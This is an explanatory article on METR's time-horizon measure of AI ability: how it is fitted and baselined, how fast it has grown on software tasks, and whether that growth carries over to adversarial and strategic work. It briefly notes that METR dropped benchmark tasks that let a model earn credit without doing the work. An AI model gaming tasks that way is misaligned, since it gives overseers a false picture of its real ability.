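# Whether the growth of AI time horizons on software tasks carries over to adversarial and strategic tasks

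## What a time horizon measures and what makes a task adversarial

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in units of human working time. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, and find the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

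The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran models released since 2019 on 170 tasks. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months, with signs of faster growth towards the end. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulator run thirty times faster.

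Nearly all of these tasks belong to software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A program marks the answer, and the AI almost never faces anyone trying to make it fail. Much human work, such as negotiating, playing poker or running a shop, instead involves people who respond to what others do, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right. Whether time horizons grow as quickly on such work is a separate empirical question, and a few definitions help keep it clear.

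Thomas Kwa, the first author of the founding paper, described a time horizon in a January 2026 note for METR as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. People most often misread it as the length of time an AI can run unattended. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that AI agents (models equipped with tools such as a command line) usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out. Even if an AI worked through those problems for a week, its time horizon would still reflect the length of a single problem.

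The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is largely an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. METR looked at how OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Trying again after a failure therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests.

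### Human baselines

Time horizons are measured against a human baseline, which is the time skilled people took on each task. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, because human completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and a few very slow people would raise an ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues defend leaving out failed attempts partly by arguing that many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to models, since the pay scheme rewarded them for giving up early and moving on to something easier.

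When a task has no valid human completion time, an expert estimates one. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer (METR 2026). Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks as relying on expert estimates. METR advises against trusting any time horizon above 16 hours measured with this suite.

The baseline times come from contractors who know the field but have never seen the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave them real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The AIs' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times, so a two-hour time horizon is best read as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer.

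Human completion times are therefore a rough measure of task length. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another shifts them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28–47%. If every task is really twice as long as the baseline shows, every model's time horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time,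 and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, that METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks.

### The fitted curve

To get from runs to a time horizon, METR scores each run as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve to the results, separately for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and the slope β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the software suite is roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

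Suppose a model with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6 attempts an eight-hour task. Eight hours is two doublings beyond two hours, so the bracket is −2, and multiplying by β gives −1.2. The predicted success rate is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The curve is rather shallow, and the same model should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The 80% time horizon comes off the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 doublings shorter than two hours, which is about 24 minutes. For any success rate q the rule is:

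h_q = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/β)

With this slope the 80% time horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% one, and Kwa and colleagues report a factor of 4 to 6 for actual models. (METR often writes the formula with natural logarithms of time. The same slope then comes out as 0.87 instead of 0.6, which can confuse anyone comparing documents.)

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement of reliability, and failures on very easy tasks can change the whole fit. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This strictly improved the model's results, but it also made the fitted curve steeper, so the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 while the 80% time horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

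The method also requires that the time a task takes humans predict how difficult it is for the AI. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon at success rate q as the task length at which the success curve crosses q, which gives a single number only if the curve keeps falling. If β were 0.25, the two-hour model would have an 80% time horizon of under three minutes and a 38% chance of success at eight hours, so we would learn very little about it from the two-hour figure. METR considers slopes below 0.25 too weak for a time horizon to mean much, and it had this problem with questions about videos, where the length of the video barely affected success.

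Even on software, longer tasks aren't always much harder for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Level gap, doubling time and lag

People tend to confuse three quantities when comparing two domains. The level gap is the ratio between their time horizons at one date. The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the best models' time horizon to double within one domain. The lag is how many months later one domain reaches a given time horizon than the other.

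If both domains grow at the same rate, the three are tied together:

lag = doubling time × log₂(level gap)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the trailing domain has to make up, and each takes one doubling time. A 50-fold gap is 5.64 doublings, which at four months each is a lag of about 23 months.

These numbers are close to a real case. In early 2025 the time horizon for operating a computer through its visual interface was about 50 times shorter than for software and maths, with a similar doubling time, and METR put it about two years behind. "Fifty times worse" and "two years behind" describe the same data but leave quite different impressions. Bad baselines also affect the lag less than the ratio. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the lag changes by 1.2 doublings, or about five months.

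The formula doesn't hold when growth rates differ. Suppose the time horizon for software doubles every four months and the horizon for some other domain doubles every eight. Over two years, the software horizon doubles six times, a factor of 64, and the other doubles three times, a factor of 8. A 50-fold gap between them would therefore grow eightfold, to 400-fold.

In that case, the lag also depends on the level being compared. At the start of those two years, software had passed the other domain's current level 23 months earlier. But the other domain, at its slower pace, would need 45 months to reach the level software had just reached. Every further doubling of the target level adds four months to the lag. Growth rates can differ this much. In METR's comparison, the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months.

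For forecasting, the growth rate of time horizons matters far more than a gap in their level. Kwa and colleagues work through an example with OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month time horizon, meaning 167 working hours, is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If the true starting point were half as high, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be another 4.8 years later. Outside software, the growth rate is also harder to measure than the gap, because it requires comparable tests of several generations of models, while one test of a single generation shows a gap in level at best.

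### Adversarial and strategic tasks

A task is adversarial if another party gains from the agent's failure and acts to cause it. Bad weather doesn't make farming adversarial, because a storm gains nothing by ruining a harvest. Competing for a job isn't adversarial either if the rival applicants, who gain when a candidate does badly, do nothing to cause it, as is usually the case.

In a strategic task, the best action depends on what others will do and on effects that appear later. Many tasks, such as a trade war, are both adversarial and strategic, but a task can be one without the other. Two friendly companies planning a joint product launch have a strategic problem and no adversary. A single round of rock-paper-scissors is adversarial but not strategic, because there are no later effects to plan for.

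The opponent in an adversarial task may be fixed or adaptive. If a programmer's code has to survive a fixed list of malicious inputs, the programmer can probe the list, find out what it misses, and rely on those gaps from then on. An adaptive opponent changes its play in response to the agent's behaviour, so a trick that worked once may stop working. It also makes the task's length harder to measure, since the time a person needs to win depends on the opponent.

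METR's original tasks contain very little adversarial interaction. Kwa and colleagues say the limitations of their suite include the absence of other agents, mostly static environments, and a general tolerance of single mistakes. They contrast this tolerance with chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. The closest to an exception are five tasks that involve writing code to withstand an adversary. Kwa and colleagues also scored most of their tasks for "messiness", a count of 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy benchmark, including whether other agents or programs will exploit the agent's weak play.

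The remaining distinction is how soon the agent learns whether it has succeeded. Fast feedback arrives in time to correct the work, as when a programmer runs the tests after each change, while delayed feedback arrives long after the decisions that led to it. Agents had trouble even with limited feedback in METR's suite. In two of the tasks that were hardest for their length, the AI had to guess a hidden function, and every probe counted against it.

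Delay also affects how models learn. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and maths because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a research direction.

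Putting the opponent and the delay together gives four kinds of task:

| | Fast feedback | Delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No adaptive opponent** | Fixing a bug until the automatic tests pass | Choosing a research direction |
| **Adaptive opponent** | Playing a five-minute game of chess | Running a shop against a rival who answers every price change |

The borders between these categories are a bit fuzzy. The chess player knows the result within minutes but may never work out which move lost the game. The shopkeeper sees each day's takings that night but learns only after a year or so whether the price war was worth starting. A hacking exercise against a server that nobody is defending belongs in the top left with the bug fix, despite its hostile subject, because nothing on the server reacts to the attack.

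METR's software trend comes almost entirely from tasks in that top-left cell. The shop differs from those tasks in both the opponent and the delay, so a gap between the two could come from either. Comparing chess with bug fixing comes closer to isolating the effect of the opponent, and comparing research directions with bug fixing comes closer to isolating the effect of the delay, though the skills also differ in both pairs.

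## How fast time horizons have grown on software tasks

Since 2019, the time horizon of the best models on software tasks has doubled about every seven months. The latest figure for the doubling time, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. Growth has sped up, though how much depends on the period and tasks chosen.

### From two seconds to a working week

The first model in the series, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% time horizon grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days. o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain, which suggests that growth was already accelerating.

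In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because they were confusing, had a faulty marking program, or let a model earn credit without doing the work. METR then re-estimated 14 models, none of them from before 2023. To cover the whole period, it combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as on the old suite. But recent growth looked faster on the new suite, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 on the old suite, and since 2024 of 89 days, compared with 109.

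The main change was in the tasks. The estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two suites share most of their tasks, but switching between them still changed the doubling time by about a fifth.

The new suite soon became too easy, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by March Cotra was guessing over 100 hours for the end of the year. The suite had 19 tasks that METR expected to take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time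 and four reliably. Because so few tasks were still too hard for it, the confidence interval on its time horizon was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. The series on that suite ended in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including research tasks that call for judgment, on which models did worse than on coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the update's main figures from the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length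 of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | recent models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10-fold |

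Faisal and Newsroom America both describe the original chart as showing time horizons doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the doubling time since 2023 on the later suite.

The November rate falls between METR's two January figures for recent years, so growth seems to have continued at about the same pace during 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Reaching a 40-hour week takes 2.9 more doublings, or ten and a half months at 3.6 months per doubling, which would put the first week-long time horizon in early October 2026. A week-long horizon is well past Cotra's January forecast and well short of the March one, although both forecasts were about slightly different tasks from the new ones.

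### Why growth sped up

The faster growth began around 2024, when AI companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability at about that time (*Have AI capabilities accelerated*). These measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

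*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on Time Horizon 1.1, put the new pace of growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total computing spending only while it is a small share of the total. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

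Two growth rates might carry over to adversarial and strategic tasks. The seven-month doubling time describes a period mostly before reasoning models, while the faster 3.6-month doubling time may depend on training against answers that a program can check. Time horizons in a domain where success takes months to confirm could therefore grow at the slower rate but not the faster one. Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 11, and the faster rate by about 100.

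### How solid the trend is

The time horizon of any single model is a rough estimate. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The larger suite narrowed the interval to about 3 to 12 hours.

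The growth rate is more certain, partly because an error that changes every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it, and partly because the series covers a large range. Time horizons doubled 13.2 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, so a factor-of-two error at one end would change the doubling time by only about 8%.

Over short periods, the same error does far more damage. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Kwa reports a concern of Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Some rough numbers show how much is at stake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings,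 or one every 3.7 months. Suppose METR had overestimated the long tasks, so that Opus 4.5's real time horizon was half as long while Sonnet's was correct. There would then be only 1.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 6.4 months, and the acceleration would almost disappear. (If METR had underestimated the long tasks, growth would have been even faster than it looked.)

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check only partly settles this. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, and including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals on time horizons by a modest 14%. But ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger contractors took the harder tasks. That error matters here because it would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

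### Whether each doubling is equally hard

The fitted curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped that assumption and let the data decide. Their simpler model is

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the ability of a given AI, t is the human time, and f converts human time into difficulty. In METR's version f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian made it a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces, and required only that it never fall. All 26 AIs share the same f. To test the model they repeatedly fitted it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. It beat a straight-line version on all twelve of their measures of accuracy.

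GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and GPT-4o had one of about five minutes in 2024. Both of METR's faster rates therefore start on the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so some of that growth required little improvement in the models. The flat stretch may also explain why GPT-4's estimates fell so far when METR changed the tasks. But it can't fully explain the acceleration, because the growth from 60 to 320 minutes during 2025 lies entirely beyond it.

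Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their fit nor METR's uses release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line. When they plotted the ability scores (α) without converting them into time, the rescaled scores almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons. But they warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could change beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours. Difficulty might level off again or rise steeply for tasks that take several days, in which case a week-long time horizon would mean something different from what the earlier trend suggests.

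Other software benchmarks give different growth rates. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They suspect the difference comes from how the human times were measured. The SWE-bench times are estimates for a maintainer who knows the code, and may be shorter than a contractor's times, especially on easy issues. That would make weaker models' time horizons too short and growth look too fast. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance jobs with real payments, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Kwa had expected price to be a decent stand-in for hours and says he still doesn't know why it isn't.

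Doubling times on two software benchmarks differ by a factor of two, so comparisons with other kinds of work call for caution. If time horizons appeared to take twice as long to double on poker as on software, for example, the way people had measured task length could be enough to explain the difference.

According to Kwa's note, the selection of tasks may be biased, because designers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. AI companies can also train on anything a program can mark, so it is hard to make an automatically marked task that doesn't overestimate how well models do on real work.

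It is also unclear what a time horizon of several weeks would mean. Cotra points out that, unlike a one-hour bug fix, a month-long software project can usually be divided among several people working at once. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. Kwa notes that most months-long human work involves collaboration, and that METR's suite has no tasks requiring repeated interaction with a person.

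Strategic tasks are harder to split into parts that people can work on in parallel. A shopkeeper in a price war can't have a colleague work out next month's prices while she sets this month's, because next month's prices depend on how the rival responds to this month's.

### Messier software tasks

METR's software data include one test that bears on adversarial work. It began when Kwa and colleagues classified 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 had done so in 2. The newer model was much better at changing course after a mistake, but models still seemed to struggle where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information they needed.

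To test this impression, the researchers scored 104 of their tasks for messiness, leaving out the single-step ones that take people under a minute. Several of the 16 features are close to what makes a task adversarial or strategic:

- another agent or process exploits weak play
- the agent can make mistakes that it cannot undo
- the environment changes even when the agent does nothing
- the agent has to coordinate with others in real time
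- resources are limited, or the agent cannot easily start again
- it is hard to work out what would have happened after a different choice

The last of these is a large part of why delayed feedback is difficult. Most of the other features concern how unclear or unfamiliar the work is, such as whether the instructions explain the scoring, whether the agent can check its own answer, and whether the situation is novel.

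Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of the tasks predicted. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. For a model with an even chance of success and a slope of 0.6, that is about the same drop as from half a doubling in task length. Five extra points would then be equivalent to 2.7 doublings, making the time horizon more than six times shorter. At a doubling time of four months, the time horizon on the messier tasks would lag by about eleven months.

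However, when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a less messy group and a messier one, success rates rose over time at a similar pace in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group. This suggests that messiness lowers success rates but doesn't slow their growth, which is the most encouraging result in the software data for anyone who expects the trend to carry over.

The main objection is that hardly any of the tasks were very messy. The average score was about 3 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, so the messier group was messy only compared with the other tasks in the benchmark. Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. They accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of work that software engineers do, and Kwa wrote in a later note that there is too little data for some analyses of subsets.

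The comparison also used success rates rather than doubling times. In the fitted curve, a rise in the log-odds of success equals the slope times the number of doublings in the time horizon. The same rise therefore means more doublings on messy tasks if success falls less steeply with task length there, and fewer if it falls more steeply. It would be hard to estimate a separate slope for each group with only about a hundred tasks, ranging in length from a minute to 30 hours.

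The total messiness score is a poor guide to adversarial tasks in particular. A task with no opponent can score five points for vague instructions, missing tests and unfamiliar tools. Chess would score points because opponents exploit weak play, moves cannot be undone, and the board changes on the opponent's turn. It would score few other points, because its rules are explicit and its result is clear. Its total would be close to the average for METR's suite, so a split by total score could easily have put chess in the less messy group.

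## METR's comparison of time horizons across other domains

In July 2025 METR checked whether software is a special case. It estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, maths contests, competitive programming and operating a computer, and compared them with its own software suite. On most of the benchmarks, time horizons doubled about as fast as on software, although on some they were far shorter. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the time horizons are out of date. The growth rates are still useful, and METR still cited the study on its measurements page in May 2026.

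### Estimating time horizons from published scores

METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. It then fitted the same curve it had used for software, with two changes.

The first change allows for guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so the curve needs a floor:

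P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The chance of a correct guess, c, is 1/n for a question with n options, zero for a free-response question, and 1/1000 for the AIME, an American maths contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. When a four-option question is as long as the model's time horizon, the predicted score is 62.5%, because the model guesses correctly on some of the questions it can't work out.

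The second change accounts for human failure. METR divides the human time by the share of people who succeed, which gives the total time spent if one person after another attempts the task until somebody completes it. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks that an AI does through a computer's screen, people succeed 72% of the time, so a two-minute task counts as 2 minutes 46 seconds. METR did not make this correction for its own software tasks, which may make the software time horizons look too short compared with the others.

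METR's method for estimating h and β depended on how detailed the published scores were. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, has separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. For benchmarks with this much detail, METR used maximum likelihood, choosing the values of h and β that made the observed scores most probable. When a benchmark has only a total score, many pairs of values fit equally well, so METR set β to 0.6, the average on its software suite, and chose the h at which the curve's average prediction matched the score. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a β below 0.25.

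The assumed slope directly affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people 20 minutes, and the best score rises from 50% to 90% in a year. The odds of success rise from one to nine, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Dividing by a slope of 0.6 gives 3.7 doublings, which takes the time horizon from 20 minutes to over four hours. If the true slope were 1.2, the time horizon would double only 1.8 times, to 71 minutes. The same scores therefore give a doubling time of 3.3 months with a slope of 0.6 and 6.6 months with a slope of 1.2.

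METR overestimated growth on LiveCodeBench when it ignored the difficulty levels and assumed a slope of 0.6, because the benchmark's real slope is much steeper. The same shortcut worked well on METR's own software suite, where time horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method and always within a factor of two. But this was an easy test, since 0.6 is the average slope of that suite.

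The human times are also rough, and Kwa supplied some of them himself. For MATH, a set of contest problems, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he estimated 8, 20 and 40 minutes for the three difficulty levels, based on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

The AIME shows how much such choices can matter. It has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, and then divided by estimated human success rates, which run from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. On these assumptions the last question takes about 24 minutes but counts as four hours. The correction stretches a fivefold range of task lengths to almost fiftyfold, so a model that progresses from the easiest questions to the hardest gains 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3. METR's doubling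 time for mock versions of the exam was about three months. Without the correction it would have been around seven. (The correction is defensible, since a question that nine people in ten get wrong really is harder than its 24 minutes suggest.)

### Results

| Domain | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
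| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter, so roughly 1 to 2.5 minutes | similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving system | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no usable figure | no usable figure |

METR's software suite is in the middle of the main group of domains, so neither its time horizons nor their growth rate resulted from an unusual choice of tasks. METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain.

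Among the domains METR compared, computer use gives the most reason to expect the software trend to carry over to adversarial and strategic tasks. Its time horizon was far shorter than that for software but was growing at a similar rate. If adversarial tasks followed the same pattern, their time horizon would trail software's by a fixed number of months, and forecasters could predict it by shifting the software trend to a later date.

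But the evidence for this is thin. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so its estimate of the growth rate depends on the slope it assumed. The first item on its list of follow-up experiments is to get task-by-task results for OSWorld and for WebArena, a similar benchmark of website tasks. METR also says it had hardly any domains with short time horizons, so it can't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

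It is also unclear why the gap was so large. The OSWorld paper examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of them, often after the model had planned the steps correctly. Inaccurate clicking would be a fairly superficial weakness, but models were about as far behind on WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure instead of looking at an image of it.

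The gap may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Going from 2 minutes to 100 takes 5.6 doublings, and 3.9 of them fall between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks get only slightly harder as they get longer. If computer tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, relatively little improvement would close most of the fiftyfold gap.

### Why video length and job prices don't work

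Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, depends only weakly on clip length. Google's model answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Such a small drop over about five doublings of clip length implies a slope of about 0.15, well below the cut-off. Extending the curve, METR found that success would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, but this does not mean that the model could do 17 hours of human work.

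One possible explanation was that long videos are mostly irrelevant footage. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that the number of steps needed to answer a question stays about the same however long the video is. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would take, because they can skip to the relevant parts.

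METR couldn't derive a usable time horizon from the prices of freelance programming jobs either, because the prices didn't predict whether a model would succeed. It recommends instead reporting how much of the available money a model earns.

Anyone measuring strategic tasks could easily make the same mistake. A business simulation may cover a year, and a poker match may last thousands of hands. We can't tell from either number how long a skilled person would need to do equally well, or whether a longer run is harder for an AI.

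On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, weaker models did worse on the questions that took experts longer, but the best models did about equally well on all of them. The best models' time horizons were too long for the questions to measure, so METR dropped the affected results.

### How close driving comes to an opponent

None of the nine benchmarks has an opponent that plays to win. METR mentions competitive games only in a footnote, as an example of how much AI ability can differ between similar-looking domains. It notes that computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019.

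METR also warns that its sample favours domains where AI does well, for much the same reasons that Kwa gave for software tasks. The finding that growth was exponential in every domain it sampled therefore covers only the kinds of task that people turn into benchmarks. METR gives management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, as examples of what is missing.

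Other traffic in the Tesla data is the closest thing to an opponent in METR's comparison. Driving isn't divided into separate tasks, so METR used the average distance Teslas travel before the driver takes over, as reported by owners through surveys and tracking apps. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a takeover as success on an hour-long task. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half when t is k ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that is taken over every 100 minutes on average therefore has a 50% time horizon of about 69 minutes.

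By this measure, Tesla's system improved by 0.6 doublings a year, or about 1.5-fold, compared with eightfold a year for software at a four-month doubling time. The presence of other people on the road may seem to explain the slower growth.

Driving is sometimes strategic. Whether a car should pull out into traffic, for example, depends on whether the next driver will slow down. But driving is barely adversarial, because other drivers don't gain from a failure and may be hurt by one. At most, they exploit an automated car's caution. A driver who learns that automated cars always brake may adapt by cutting in front of them, but this usually delays the automated car by a few seconds and doesn't make it fail.

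The count of takeovers also mixes different causes. A person may take over because another car swerved, or because the system missed an exit or misread the lane markings. METR's data don't separate these causes, so they can't show whether takeovers caused by other drivers are declining more slowly than those caused by navigation or lane-reading errors.

There are other explanations for the slow growth. Owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. If they use it on harder roads as it improves, the distance between takeovers will grow more slowly than the system's ability. Tesla is also probably well behind Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR is unsure how to interpret the claim. Waymo also doesn't publish the data needed to calculate a time horizon. Its cars share the road with the same sort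 of drivers, so other drivers can't fully explain Tesla's results.

The Tesla figure shows that growth in one domain can be five times slower than in another over the same years. It provides very little evidence about how opponents affect growth, and even less about language models, which are a different kind of system.

### Estimates since July 2025

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates time horizons across several benchmarks without timing people. It uses AI models' performance on a task to infer how long the task would take a person. The best models of late 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes. Both had been doubling roughly every six months, in line with METR's figure of 196 days for software since 2019.

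This method can hide the differences between domains that matter here, so it provides weaker independent support for a common growth rate than it appears to. If human time is inferred from how difficult a task is for AIs, a domain where AIs are unusually weak looks like a domain of long tasks. A two-minute computer task that most models fail could count as hours of work, and the large gap that METR found for computer use would disappear. A game that people learn in an afternoon but AIs play badly would also be mistaken for a long task.

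Computer use has improved a lot since METR's study. In 2025, when the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of the year. OpenAI now reports results on a successor, OSWorld 2.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September 2026, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With METR's assumed slope, that gain corresponds to about half a doubling of the time horizon. OpenAI also reports that the AI runs for roughly 40 minutes per task, but without human completion times there is no way to convert the scores into a time horizon and check whether computer use is still two years behind.

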